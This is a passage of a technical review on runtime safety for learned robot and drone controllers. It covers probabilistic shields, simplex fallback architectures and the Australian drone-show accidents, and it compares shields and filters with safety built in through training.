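If a robot's wheels can slip on any move, a shield of the kind described so far may forbid almost everything, because it blocks an action that has even a tiny chance of leading to a collision. A probabilistic shield tolerates some risk. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\min}(s')$$

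where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$, and $V_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of an accident that any policy can achieve from there. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a chosen threshold. If no action qualifies, it offers those with the lowest risk.

The formula assumes that the robot will behave as safely as possible after this action. But the robot may take another risk at the next step, and the shield checks each step separately. If the robot takes an action with a 1% chance of an accident at each of 100 steps, a shield with a 1% threshold allows all of them, and the chance of an accident during the run is 63%.

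*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. The first two each offer a choice between a safe action and one with a 10% risk of an accident, and the last carries an unavoidable 10% risk. Taking only one of the risky actions gives a total risk of $1-0.9^2=19\%$, so a shield that checks each action separately against a 20% threshold allows both. A robot that takes both has an accident with probability $1-0.9^3=27.1\%$. The second risky action is acceptable only if the robot did not take the first, so the shield needs a memory of past actions.

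Even with memory, no shield can guarantee the limit and still allow every policy that meets it. Suppose a robot is equally likely to enter the left or right aisle, each aisle offers a safe action and one that causes a crash, and the limit on the probability of a crash is 50%. A policy that crashes in only one aisle meets the limit, whichever aisle it is. The shield can't observe what a robot in one aisle would have done in the other, so to allow all such policies it must allow the crash action in both aisles. It then also allows a policy that always crashes.

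Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that keep the limit and allow as much as they can. The program starts with the strict shield and goes through choices recorded in earlier runs, permitting each one only if the worst combination of permitted choices still meets the limit. An online version updates the shield between runs. Updating it during a run would break the guarantee, because the shield could then allow the fatal action in whichever aisle came up.

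The team tested the shields on two grid models of a delivery drone, with about 1,900 and 87,000 states. Both include obstacles and a zone where the drone can crash into other drones. The greedy policy pursues deliveries and ignores safety. In the table, each shield's column gives the probability of an accident in a run, followed in brackets by the share of the policy's actions that the shield allows. The step-limited shield allows any action that adds no more than a set amount of risk.

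| Model and policy | Limit per run | No shield | Strict shield | Step-limited shield | Run-limited shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, greedy | 5% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 0.1% (21%) | 5.0% (26%) |
| Small, greedy | 20% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 20.0% (66%) |
| Large, greedy | 5% | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 0% (16%) | 5.0% (26%) |
| Large, greedy | 20% | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 20.0% (74%) |
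| Large, random | 5% | 100% | 0% (76%) | 10.1% (76%) | 5.0% (77%) |

The step-limited shield exceeded the limit in two of these five cases, and in one of them it never intervened. The run-limited shield always met the limit, but with these policies it used the whole allowance.

With the strict shield, the drone had no accidents, because in these models it can always avoid them. However, the shield overrules about four in five of the greedy policy's actions. In the large model with a limit of 5%, the drone goes from no accidents to an accident in one run in 20, while the share of allowed actions rises by only ten percentage points. The comparison doesn't include the number of deliveries, so it doesn't show how much more useful work the drone does by taking the extra risk.

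The online shield, the slowest, handled about 700 decisions a second in the small model, so computing time is not an obstacle at this size.

### The guarantee holds in the model

A shield's safety proof covers all the outcomes its model allows, but only those. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use to construct a shield, the robots win automatically if the environment does something the model rules out, and the shield no longer has to guarantee safety after that.

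In the corridor example, a shield built from a model that leaves out sliding would let blue set off from distance 2, and blue could then slide into orange. Leaving out the walls can also cause a collision. If blue is in the leftmost cell with orange beside it and both choose "left", blue can't move and orange drives into it, but a model that records only the distance between them predicts that they will stay one cell apart.

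Delay can defeat the shield in the same way. Suppose the robots are at distance 3 and each command takes effect one step late. The shield allows both to approach. At the next check they haven't moved yet, so it lets them approach again. The first pair of commands then brings them side by side. The shield now commands both to stay, but the second pair of approach commands takes effect first, and the robots collide.

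An engineer can include the delay by making the pending commands part of the state. This multiplies the number of states by nine for two robots with three actions each, and by 390,625 for eight robots with five actions each.

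## When should a fallback controller take over, and what should it do?

A fallback controller, unlike a filter or shield, takes full control of the robot until the danger has passed. It has to take over in time, and its action has to account for nearby robots.

### The simplex architecture

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes the standard arrangement. A complex controller normally runs the machine, a simple, trusted controller stands by as the fallback, and a decision module chooses between them at every step. Safety depends only on the fallback and the decision module, so nobody has to prove anything about the complex controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement as the runtime layer of its proposed design for machines with learned components.

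The decision module relies on the set $R$ of recoverable states, from which the fallback can still prevent a collision. It isn't enough for the present state to be in $R$, because the learned controller will act again before the module can intervene. Suppose the module decides every $T$ seconds, and a switch takes effect up to $\delta$ seconds after the measurement that prompted it. If the module leaves the learned controller in charge now, the fallback can take effect at the latest $T+\delta$ seconds from now. The learned controller may therefore continue only if

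$$\text{Reach}_{T+\delta}(x)\subseteq R$$

where $\text{Reach}_{T+\delta}(x)$ contains every state the robot could be in by then, whatever the learned controller commands. No state on the way may be a collision either. If this check passes now and fails next time, the fallback still starts from a recoverable state. The argument repeats at every step, so a robot that passes the first check stays safe as long as the model and the assumed delay are right.

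For example, a drone flies towards a wall at 4 metres per second. Its fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so the drone can stop within 1.6 metres. The module decides every 0.02 seconds, the delay is 0.1 seconds, and the learned controller could accelerate towards the wall at 5 metres per second squared in the meantime. The required distance is then

$$4(0.12)+\tfrac12\cdot5\,(0.12)^2+\frac{(4+0.6)^2}{2\cdot5}=2.63\text{ metres}$$

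The module has to switch about a metre earlier than the braking distance alone would suggest.

### A weak fallback restricts a good policy

With 3 metres of free space, the same rule lets the learned controller fly at up to 4.3 metres per second. If the fallback brakes at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the limit falls to 3.0 metres per second. The module can't rely on the learned controller to stop much faster, even if it could, because nobody has proved that it will.

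The same thing happens when a strong fallback can do more than its designer can prove. If the designer's estimate of $R$ is too small, the module switches too early and the robot loses performance, but if the estimate is too large, the module may switch too late to avoid a collision.

### When to hand control back

Returning control as soon as the check passes would cause rapid switching. In the wall example, 0.02 seconds of braking brings the drone 8 centimetres closer but reduces the distance it needs to stop by 10 centimetres. The check soon passes, the learned controller accelerates, and the module has to intervene again.

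Hysteresis prevents this by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. If the fallback keeps control until the drone has half a metre to spare, it brakes for about 0.4 seconds, slowing the drone to 1.9 metres per second. If the rule required a full metre, however, the drone could never meet it by braking, because it has only 96 centimetres to spare even at a standstill. It would hover in front of the wall until its battery ran down, unless the fallback could also back away.

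Some designs avoid abrupt switching by blending the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger grows. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that conflicting commands can cancel each other out. If the learned controller steers left around a pillar and the fallback steers right, an equal blend sends the robot straight into it.

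### Choosing among several fallbacks

Jäger and colleagues tested a simplex architecture that chooses between two fallbacks while the robot is moving. Their wheeled delivery robot has to stay within 1 metre of its path. Both fallbacks steer towards a point further along the path, one at a desired speed of 1 metre per second and the other at 1.5. The slower one can recover from more states, but the faster one usually recovers sooner.

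A program computes the recoverable states before the robot drives. It divides the possible combinations of sideways error and heading error into cells and, for each cell, computes bounds on every path the robot could take under the fallback. It keeps the cell if all these paths stay within the 1-metre limit and reach a small region around the planned path where the fallback is provably stable. It repeats this for different ranges of path curvature, which takes about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop.

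While driving, the robot estimates the curvature of the path ahead and combines only the results for the bends on that path. This gives a larger set of recoverable states than one that must be valid for every possible bend, so the main controller has more freedom.

The module permits a command if at least one fallback could recover from the predicted next state, and it stores the fastest one that could. If no fallback could recover, the stored one takes over. During the recovery, the module may change to a faster fallback but never back to a slower one, so it can't switch between them indefinitely. The main controller regains control once the robot is close to the path. Making this return condition up to 20% stricter had no systematic effect in simulation, because the return region was already well inside the boundary at which a fallback takes over.

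In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the team reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. With both fallbacks available, the main controller kept control until the error averaged 0.44 metres, about a tenth more than with either fallback alone (0.41 and 0.39 metres).

The benefit was less clear on the real robot. The table combines tests with injected faults on circular tracks of three curvatures. Look-ahead is how far into the future the module predicts the effect of a command.

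| Look-ahead | One fallback: violations / interventions | Largest error | Two fallbacks: violations / interventions | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 19 / 36 | 11.4 m | 8 / 12 | 10.8 m |
| 0.25 s | 27 / 42 | 2.3 m | 9 / 16 | 2.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 0 / 86 | 0.94 m | 3 / 43 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0 / 46 | 0.68 m | 0 / 24 | 0.58 m |

In the idealised simulation, looking ahead one control step, 0.05 seconds, was enough to keep the robot within the limit. On the real robot, it led to errors of up to 11 metres because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors. The team had to look 15 times as far ahead, 0.75 seconds, to keep the robot within the limit in every set-up. They chose that look-ahead by trial and error, so the mathematical proof doesn't cover it.

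With a half-second look-ahead, all three violations occurred in tests with two fallbacks available. If the number of fallbacks made no difference, this would happen only about 4% of the time. Jäger and colleagues traced the violations to direct switches to the faster fallback during a recovery. A choice of fallbacks can therefore add a new way to fail, because each switch between them relies on the same imperfect prediction.

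The team also had a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, drive an urban test track three times. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, a fallback intervened briefly once per run on average, not counting activations at the start and end, which the team excluded. The largest error was 0.41 metres. Three runs provide little evidence about rare failures, and the robot drove with no others nearby. The decision module took 0.03 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.1 milliseconds at most, well within the 50-millisecond control period.

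### A safe fallback may not finish the task

In *PA-SaR*, Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026) measured how often a simulated robot searching a burning building completes its task under a shield and a fallback. The PA-SaR search-and-rescue framework also covers teams of robots, but this comparison used only one robot.

The robot had 500 steps to find six victims on a 20-by-20 grid. On unstable ground, it could slip into a neighbouring cell. A shield checked each command from the learned policy against what the robot had seen. It rejected a move if the target cell was dangerous, or if the robot could slip from there into fire, a victim or high-risk ground. A planner then replaced the rejected command, allowing for a slip at every step of its plan.

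In another version, the planner took over permanently after the robot had gone 40 consecutive steps without seeing a new cell. This completion fallback responds to a lack of progress rather than to danger. All controllers ran on the same 250 maps.

| Controller | Found all victims | Collisions per run | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 43% | 117.7 | 12 ms |
| Learned policy with shield | 30% | 0 | 40 ms |
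| Shield and completion fallback | 40% | 0 | 53 ms |
| Cautious planner alone | 36% | 0 | 129 ms |
| Planner that ignores slipping | 94% | 0.2 | 274 ms |

The shield eliminated collisions with walls and victims but also reduced the success rate from 43% to 30%. Adding the completion fallback raised the success rate to 40%, but the fallback planner then issued about 65% of all commands, compared with about 37% under the shield alone. The combined system's success rate isn't clearly better than the 36% the planner achieved on its own ($p=0.18$). The stronger arguments for keeping the learned policy are that decisions took less than half as long and the robot saw 7 percentage points more of the building.

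The planner that ignores slipping looks like a better fallback on these maps, which had wide corridors with stable ground. It had 94% success and one collision every five runs. But in a separate test on 500 larger maps with more dangerous terrain, it had at least one collision in 48% of runs. It completed 50.2% of runs without a collision, compared with 34.4% for the cautious planner and 81.2% for a third planner, which allowed for a slip only where the robot judged one possible. Dimša and colleagues didn't test the third planner as the fallback, though their results make it the obvious candidate.

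In the larger test, the cautious planner had more contacts with fire than the one that ignored slipping. Dimša and colleagues suggest, but haven't verified, that this may happen when the robot's own cell catches fire. The planner may then reject every escape move because the robot could slip back into the flames, so the robot waits in the fire. The simulator didn't count contacts with fire in the 250-map comparison, so the zeros in the table don't include them.

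### Checking a backup plan for a whole group

For a large group, computing all recoverable states in advance is as impractical as building one central shield. Model predictive shielding checks only the state the group is about to enter. Before the robots carry out a command from the learned controller, a computer simulates that command for one step and then the fallback until the group is safely at rest. If the simulation contains no collision, the robots carry out the command, and the computer stores the fallback part as a plan for the next step. Otherwise, the robots follow the plan stored at the previous step, so a group that starts with a valid plan always has one.

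The computation is small. A fallback that brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops a drone flying at 4 metres per second in 0.8 seconds, or 40 steps at 50 steps a second. For eight drones, the computer has to check 28 pairs at each step, or 1,120 distances in total.

The multi-agent form is called MAMPS. When a joint check fails, the system can stop every robot, but often that isn't necessary. Suppose drones A and B are converging and C is far away. The computer can repeat the simulation with only A on its fallback. If that simulation has no collisions, B and C can continue under the learned controller.

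A single simulation covers only one combination of winds, delays and neighbouring robots' movements, so the designer has to add a safety margin or simulate a range of combinations. The computation must also finish in time. Jäger and colleagues describe a related design that returns to a stored safe plan when a check takes too long.

In a distributed simplex architecture, each robot has its own learned controller, fallback and decision module. This removes the need for a central computer, but the decision module no longer has reliable information about what neighbouring robots will do. The local rules must therefore be strict enough that the whole group is safe whenever every robot follows its own rules.

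One simple way is to divide the free space. Suppose two drones are 3 metres apart and must stay at least half a metre apart. Each gets half of the remaining 2.5 metres and must always be able to stop within that 1.25 metres. With braking at 5 metres per second squared, each may approach the other at up to 3.5 metres per second and needs no information about the other's plans. If one is hovering, the whole 2.5 metres is available for the other to brake, so a central module could let it fly at 5 metres per second, while the local rule would still limit it to 3.5.

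The scheme fails if one robot's fallback does something that its neighbour's rule doesn't allow for. For example, a drone stays inside its own space if it brakes, but may cross the space of all the others if it flies home.

### What each fallback action takes for granted

No action is safe under all conditions. Hovering here means staying level and trying to keep the speed at zero, while holding position means steering back to a fixed point whenever the drone drifts.

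| Action | Neighbours | Airspace and ground | Battery and sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Those behind brake in time | Enough room ahead to stop | Little energy, a good speed estimate |
| Hover | Keep clear of the drone and its downwash | Room to drift | Enough charge to wait |
| Hold position | Can fly around it | Wind within the drone's limit | Enough charge to wait, accurate position |
| Land in place | None directly below | Clear ground without people | Enough charge to descend |
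| Climb | None directly above | Free airspace, up to the legal ceiling | Extra power now and charge for the descent later |
| Return to launch | Return paths don't cross | Clear route and landing area | Enough charge for the trip, accurate position |

Hovering can protect a single drone but obstruct a group. Suppose ten drones fly in single file at 2 metres per second, 1 metre apart, towards the only gap in a row of obstacles. The leader's monitor raises an alarm and the leader stops in the gap. Radio messages took roughly half a second in the outdoor tests by Phillips and colleagues. If the next drone starts to brake that much later, it has already covered the metre between them. If it reacts at once, the drones don't collide, but the nine behind the leader can't get through, and their own hovering blocks any drone that tries to turn back.

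Hovering worked in those outdoor tests partly because eight drones had an area about 88 metres square to themselves. A dense group needs a rule about which drones move out of the way. For example, the drones at the back could leave first, each flying to its own waiting place away from the gap, and then the leader could back out.

Fallback actions can also conflict. If one drone descends to land at 1 metre per second while another holds position 1.5 metres directly below it, they collide in about a second and a half. If both descend at the same speed, the distance between them stays the same. A group is therefore often safer when all its members take the same action, provided they start together and have room to land.

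### When a whole fleet falls back

Accidents at two drone shows in Australia are evidence of what happens when hundreds of aircraft need a fallback at once. The drones followed pre-programmed paths instead of using learned controllers, so the accidents can't be used to estimate how often learned controllers fail. But a swarm with learned controllers could use the same fallback actions and would face the same problems with them.

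*Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), covers the first show, in which an operator launched 500 small quadrotors over a harbour in Melbourne on 14 July 2023. The drones had no sensors for avoiding one another and relied on accurate positions and timing to stay about 1.5 metres apart. Each was 36 centimetres wide, so two neighbours would touch if each drifted a little under 60 centimetres towards the other.

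The wind exceeded the drones' limit of 8 metres per second shortly after launch. The control computer displayed the wind speed, but the pilot didn't know that, and the software had no alarm for it. These were the main events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot starts the launch, with a 10-second countdown |
| 15 seconds after the first take-off | 45 drones are out of position or show related errors |
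| Over the next 30 seconds | Another 78 are out of position |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm automatically starts towards the show area |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the drones to hold position, but has not selected any drones |
| 18:31:48 | A second order reaches every connected drone |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The computer loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The wind in the show area was more than twice the limit. Ordering the drones to hold position was therefore the wrong fallback for this fault, because it relied on the same assumption as the planned flight, that the drones could keep their positions in the wind.

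When the connections broke, many drones were trying to hold position, some were returning to the launch site, and others were landing where they were. Drones that return or land through a crowd of others trying to hold position increase the risk of collision. The ATSB found that the drones' inability to stay in place led to collisions, flights outside the permitted area, and automatic failsafe modes that brought most of them down into the water. Of the 500 drones, 427 were lost, and divers recovered 236 of those. The final report's figure of 427 supersedes the 440 given on an earlier ATSB page.

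The decision to switch to a fallback came too late. More than 120 drones had errors before the swarm left the launch area, but the program automatically moved them on into stronger wind. A rule that stopped the sequence when, say, 5% of the drones were out of position would have kept them near the launch site. That might not have saved them all, because the wind there was already too strong, but fewer might have ended up in the harbour. The operator has since added several points during launch where the pilots decide whether to continue, and it now sends up single drones beforehand to measure the wind. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an active wind alarm.

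Climbing would have been a poor alternative because the pilot had already raised the show to clear a boat's mast and knew that it now exceeded the approved height of 120 metres. Battery life also limits how long the drones can wait in the air. Their batteries were designed for shows of 16 to 18 minutes and the programme lasted about 10, which leaves roughly 6 to 8 minutes of reserve at the end.

The second accident happened at the Vivid Sydney festival on 25 May 2026, in a show with about 1,000 drones. The ATSB expects to complete its investigation in the last quarter of 2026, so the account so far comes mainly from the operator, Skymagic. Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet* reports Skymagic's account that an unforeseen change in radio frequency after take-off made some drones' positions unreliable, and that those drones started automatic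 landings. In that account, the pilots ordered the rest of the fleet to stop in the air, assessed the situation, and then sent the unaffected drones home.

Published counts of the fallen drones differ. Skymagic told LBC that 89 landed in the water. Cove's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* also gives 89 but reports that six of them came down on boardwalks and a bridge. City Hub's *Fireworks Replace Drone Displays as Vivid Sydney Cancels Entire Drone Program* puts 83 in the harbour and others on nearby structures. The figures would agree if 89 drones came down in total, 83 of them in the water.

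If Skymagic's account is right, holding position worked much better in Sydney because most of the drones could still determine their positions and hold them. About 9% of the fleet came down, compared with 85% in Melbourne. The same command can therefore keep most of a fleet in the air after one fault and fail after another, so the decision rule should check which of the fallback's assumptions still hold. If the wind is too strong, the drones should descend early, while they can still control where they land. If only some drones can no longer determine their positions, the others can hold position until those have come down.

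Landing in place also requires that nobody is underneath. Over a harbour, the main loss is the drones themselves. The ATSB lists no injuries, but the six drones that reached the boardwalks and the bridge could have struck someone. An article on the accident, *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), points out that the safest landing site isn't always the closest one. A drone with an unreliable position can't navigate to a better site, so the operator has to close the area below to people before takeoff.

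## Should safety be trained in, enforced at run time, or both?

Filters, shields and fallbacks correct a policy from outside. Geles and colleagues would rather put the effort into training. They think self-play without explicit safety constraints could lead to robots that are "safe by design rather than by restriction". They point out that their racing drones, unlike the human pilot, kept similar safety margins whether leading or trailing.

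The drones' reward penalises closeness and collisions but sets no hard limit. Geles and colleagues compared league play only with other ways of training, and no drone flew with a runtime filter. Their results show that better training partners prevent many collisions, but they can't rule out a further benefit from a filter. Completion was about 90% in the races with four drones, so there were still plenty of failures that a filter could have prevented.

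Developers of filters and shields reply that a trained policy comes with no guarantee of safety. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) states that learned controllers "rarely guarantee safety", whereas a filter can enforce hard limits. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) points out that a limit on average cost doesn't rule out individual unsafe actions, but treats training and enforcement as complementary. Training reduces the number of unsafe commands the policy proposes, and a shield blocks those that remain.

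Explicit rules also make accidents easier to explain. Geles and colleagues concede that responsibility is harder to establish when a policy avoids collisions through training instead of rules, and they suggest inspecting the critic's value maps. With a runtime layer, an investigator can look up which rule applied and whether the policy or the layer was in control at impact.

A third approach uses a filter during training and leaves it out of the flight. Chiu and colleagues chose it for LEARN.

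### A filter that only scores commands

While LEARN trains, the simulator computes the thrusts a barrier-function filter would have chosen. The drone still flies with the network's own thrusts, so it can crash. The reward penalizes the difference between the two sets of thrusts, scaled by the drone's distance from the edge of the safe region. It also penalizes coming close to that edge.

The reward has two stages, depending on whether the filter would change the network's command. If it wouldn't, the drone gains or loses points for progress, collision avoidance, stability, energy use and smoothness. Once the filter would intervene, the penalties for energy use and abrupt movement shrink or disappear, so the drone can swerve hard with little or no penalty. Chiu and colleagues add the barrier penalties only in the later part of training, because a filter gives no useful guidance to a network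 that can't yet fly.

Each component's contribution was measured by leaving it out. Each figure in the table is the whole-group success rate in about 50 simulated runs with eight drones. The recurrent critic is one with a memory of earlier steps.

| Barrier reward | Recurrent critic | Straight course | Swap course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late in training | Yes | 88% | 48% |
| None | Yes | 32.7% | 14% |
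| Late in training | No | 75.5% | 34% |
| None | No | 75.5% | 30% |
| Throughout training | Yes | 36.7% | 30.6% |

Without the barrier reward, whole-group success on the swap course falls from 48% (24 runs) to 14% (7 runs), a gap too large to be explained by chance variation between runs. But without the recurrent critic, the barrier reward makes almost no difference on the swap course (34% against 30%) and none on the straight course. The policy with neither component also did better than the one with only the recurrent critic. The critic's memory seems to help when combined with the barrier reward and to hurt without it, so the drop to 14% partly reflects that harm.

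A developer deciding whether to use the barrier reward would compare the best policy trained with it to the best trained without it. On the swap course, the figures are 48% with it and 30% without it, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. If each row comes from a single trained network, luck in training could also explain some of the gap. The ablation therefore supports the barrier reward, but less strongly than the headline comparison suggests.

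The last row shows why the timing of the barrier penalties matters. With the penalties active throughout training, the drones collided even less. On the swap course, the drone-to-drone collision rate was 0.010, compared with 0.100 for the standard policy. But the group failed to complete the task in 63% of those runs, compared with 24%, probably because a network penalized for closeness before it can fly well learns to stay back.

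Chiu and colleagues give two reasons for not running a filter in flight. The first is that a filter has to run at a high rate to keep its guarantee, and LEARN already uses about 70% of the drone's processor. They treat the remaining 30% as the reserve needed to finish every task on time.

The second reason is that the filter's formula needs the position and radius of each nearby obstacle. The simulator provides these exactly, but the real drone has only its distance readings.

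The second reason looks harder to overcome. GLAS, an earlier system that Chiu and colleagues mention, ran a learned policy with a safety filter 40 times a second on the same type of drone, but it received the obstacles' positions from an external camera system. LEARN's drones could perhaps run a filter that covers only their neighbours, whose positions and velocities they already receive by radio. Chiu and colleagues flew no version with a filter switched on, so their ablation compares only ways of training and can't show whether a filter helps more in training or in flight.

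### Shields on finished policies

Tomashevskiy's study isolates the effect of a runtime shield. A learned policy drives one simulated car, which has to merge into traffic, drive on a highway, cross an intersection and follow a racetrack. The shield estimates the safety cost of each proposed action from the distance to other vehicles. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the highest cost it allows at step $t$ is

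$$\tau_t=\frac{B-C_t}{T-t}\,g_t$$

where $B$ is the safety budget for the whole run, $C_t$ is the cost so far and $T$ is the number of steps. The factor $g_t$ is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. With a budget of 1 and 100 steps, the shield starts by allowing a cost of 0.01 per step. If the car has used up 0.6 by the halfway point, the limit falls to 0.4/50 = 0.008, and in traffic dense enough to halve $g_t$ it is 0.004. If an action exceeds the limit, the shield substitutes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

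| Task | Collision rate without shield | Collision rate with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 11.2% | 1.2% |
| Highway | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Intersection | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| Racetrack | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Average | 8.2% | 0.7% |

The same network drives in both columns, without retraining, so the difference comes from the shield. In the merging task with moderately changing traffic, the average smallest distance to other vehicles fell from 25.4 to 19.8 with the shield, so the car wasn't simply keeping a larger distance. The shield apparently removes the most dangerous approaches while letting the car drive closer to others in general. Its mathematical guarantee covers the estimated cost and assumes that an acceptable action is always available, so it doesn't rule out the collisions that remain.

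*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) describes a drone that was given a shield after tests exposed the limits of its learned safety layer. The drone flies through simulated forests to a series of waypoints, at little more than 1 metre per second. Its network learned by imitating an expert planner, not by reinforcement learning. In the learned safety layer, five smaller networks predict an encoded version of the next camera image, and the drone slows down or brakes if their predictions differ widely. The drone crashed 27 times in the 36 flights that Lee traced in detail, and this layer wasn't active in the last second before any of the crashes.

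The added shield has no learned parts. It remembers obstacles for 15 seconds, because the camera covers only 73 degrees, and limits how fast the drone may approach them. Horizontal movement outside the camera's view is limited to 0.7 metres per second. If the drone comes within 45 centimetres of a remembered obstacle, the shield backs it away along the path it has just flown. Lee flew the same 180 missions with and without the shield:

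| Outcome | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 38 (21.1%) | 94 (52.2%) |
| Crash | 130 (72.2%) | 40 (22.2%) |
| Out of time | 5 (2.8%) | 42 (23.3%) |
| Other | 7 (3.9%) | 4 (2.2%) |

Sixty-eight missions succeeded only with the shield, and 12 succeeded only without it. Lee had revised the design after a trial on 36 of these missions, but the success rate on the other 144 was almost the same, at 52.1%.

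More training achieved less than the shield did. A second round of imitation lowered success without the shield to 12.8%, and four variants of a third round reached between 11.1% and 15.6%. The shield raised the success rate of each of the six networks by 30 to 34 percentage points. But the extra rounds didn't fix the networks' known tendency to repeat their last command instead of responding to the camera, so a better training method might have closed more of the gap.

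Lee states that the shield carries no formal guarantee. The drone responds to commands too slowly for the proof to apply, and several distance limits can conflict. The shield therefore has to be judged by test results, just as a trained policy is, and it lacks the guarantee that is the usual argument for adding a runtime layer.

Shields don't always raise the success rate. In Lee's forest tests, a crash ended the mission, so preventing it gave the drone a chance to finish. Dimša and colleagues tested a search robot that could carry on after hitting a wall, and its shield lowered the success rate.

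Lee and Tomashevskiy each tested a single controlled robot. The obstacles were tree trunks, which don't move, or other cars, which didn't have the shield. When every robot in a group has a shield, each correction changes the situation for the robot's neighbours, whose own shields then respond. So we can't tell from either study how many collisions a shield would prevent among eight drones.

### How a filter affects what the policy learns

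A filter added after training puts the policy in situations it wasn't trained on. Suppose a drone learned to fly through a gap at 2 metres per second, and a new filter slows it to half a metre per second near the edges. The policy has rarely flown that slowly there. It may command full acceleration at every step while the filter keeps cancelling it, or the commands may switch rapidly back and forth, which engineers call chattering.

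This problem is particularly awkward for Lee's networks, because a network that repeats its last command keeps commanding zero speed after the shield has stopped the drone. Lee therefore had to add a "nudge", in which the shield turns the drone towards the next waypoint and flies it forwards for a second. Missions that ran out of time averaged 4.3 nudges, compared with 1.4 for successful ones.

Tomashevskiy gives an upper bound on how much reward a shield can cost the policy:

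$$\frac{\eta\,\Delta_r}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\eta$ is the highest probability of an intervention at any step, $\Delta_r$ is the largest reward loss from one intervention, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the shield intervenes with probability at most 2% at any step, each intervention loses at most 0.5 in reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the total loss is at most 1. The bound covers only the reward lost at the moment of intervention, not any lost later because the intervention led to a state unfamiliar to the policy.

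Training with the filter switched on avoids this mismatch but creates another problem. If the filter $F$ replaces the policy's command $a_t$ in state $s_t$ with $F(s_t,a_t)$, the policy learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,r\big(s_t,F(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

When a network is trained with a safety filter running, only the filter's corrected command affects the reward. Suppose the network can command a drone to accelerate towards a neighbour at 1 or 3 metres per second squared, and the filter replaces either command with braking at 2 metres per second squared. Both commands earn the same reward, so training doesn't teach the network to prefer the milder one or to brake by itself. If the filter later fails, or developers remove it to save computing time, the drone accelerates into its neighbour.

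The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as $w\,\|a_t-F(s_t,a_t)\|^2$. The policy then gets a higher reward by proposing commands that the filter would not change. If the weight $w$ is too high, the policy may also avoid places where the filter might act. Choi and colleagues saw this with their small drones, which passed fewer waypoints when every correction was penalized.

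Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared using a safety filter only after training with several ways of including it in training, both in simulation and on a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor. Adding the filter afterwards often made the controller perform worse and less robustly. Performance improved when the controller could learn to account for the filter. The real flights involved a single drone, so they don't show what happens when several filtered robots react to one another.

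The closest test with a group is the hardware flight by Choi and colleagues, in which three drones flew with the filter on. They finished in about half the time when the policy had also trained with the layered method. But safety didn't always improve along with speed, and near-collisions rose in the air-taxi crossing when the policy trained with the filter alone. The policy may have learned to rely on the filter to avoid collisions, but one comparison isn't enough to confirm this.

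*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a filter doesn't lower final performance if the filter is permissive enough. The intuition is that such a filter leaves the best safe behaviour available. In simulated tasks, policies trained under a filter performed as well as unfiltered ones, and sometimes better. Chiu and colleagues note that fixed barrier functions are often too conservative, so filters that use them may not be permissive enough for the proof to apply. The result also covers only the policy and filter working together, so we can't infer from it how the policy would behave alone.

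That difference can be large. In Lee's training flights, an expert planner with a complete map took over whenever the drone got into danger, and the planner did the flying between a third and half of the time.

| Training round | Success with the expert standing by | Success of the same network alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 82.6% | 21.1% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 12.8% |

From the second round to the third, the supervised results in the table improved while the solo results got worse. A good record with a safety layer in place is therefore weak evidence that the policy works well without it. The table doesn't prove that the networks had come to depend on the expert, because the solo tests took place in different forests and the networks were weak to begin with.

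To separate these effects in a group, researchers would have to train the same drones with and without a filter, then fly each policy with the filter on and off. All four tests would need the same obstacle layouts and starting positions.

### What a second layer adds

Policy quality still matters under a shield. With the same shield, the share of missions that ended in a crash ranged from 22.2% to 42.8% across Lee's six networks, a spread too wide to be due to chance. Success rates were closer together, at 43% to 52%, because the network with the most crashes had the fewest timeouts.

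But better training reduces collisions only to the extent that it prevents situations the runtime filter can't resolve. Suppose a policy gets into ten dangerous situations in 100 runs. The filter resolves nine, and the tenth ends in a collision because no sensor detected the obstacle. Better training then reduces the ten situations to two. If it prevents every kind of danger equally, collisions should fall to one in 500 runs. If it prevents only situations that the filter would have resolved anyway, the filter intervenes less often and the drones fly more smoothly, but the undetected obstacle still causes one collision in 100 runs.

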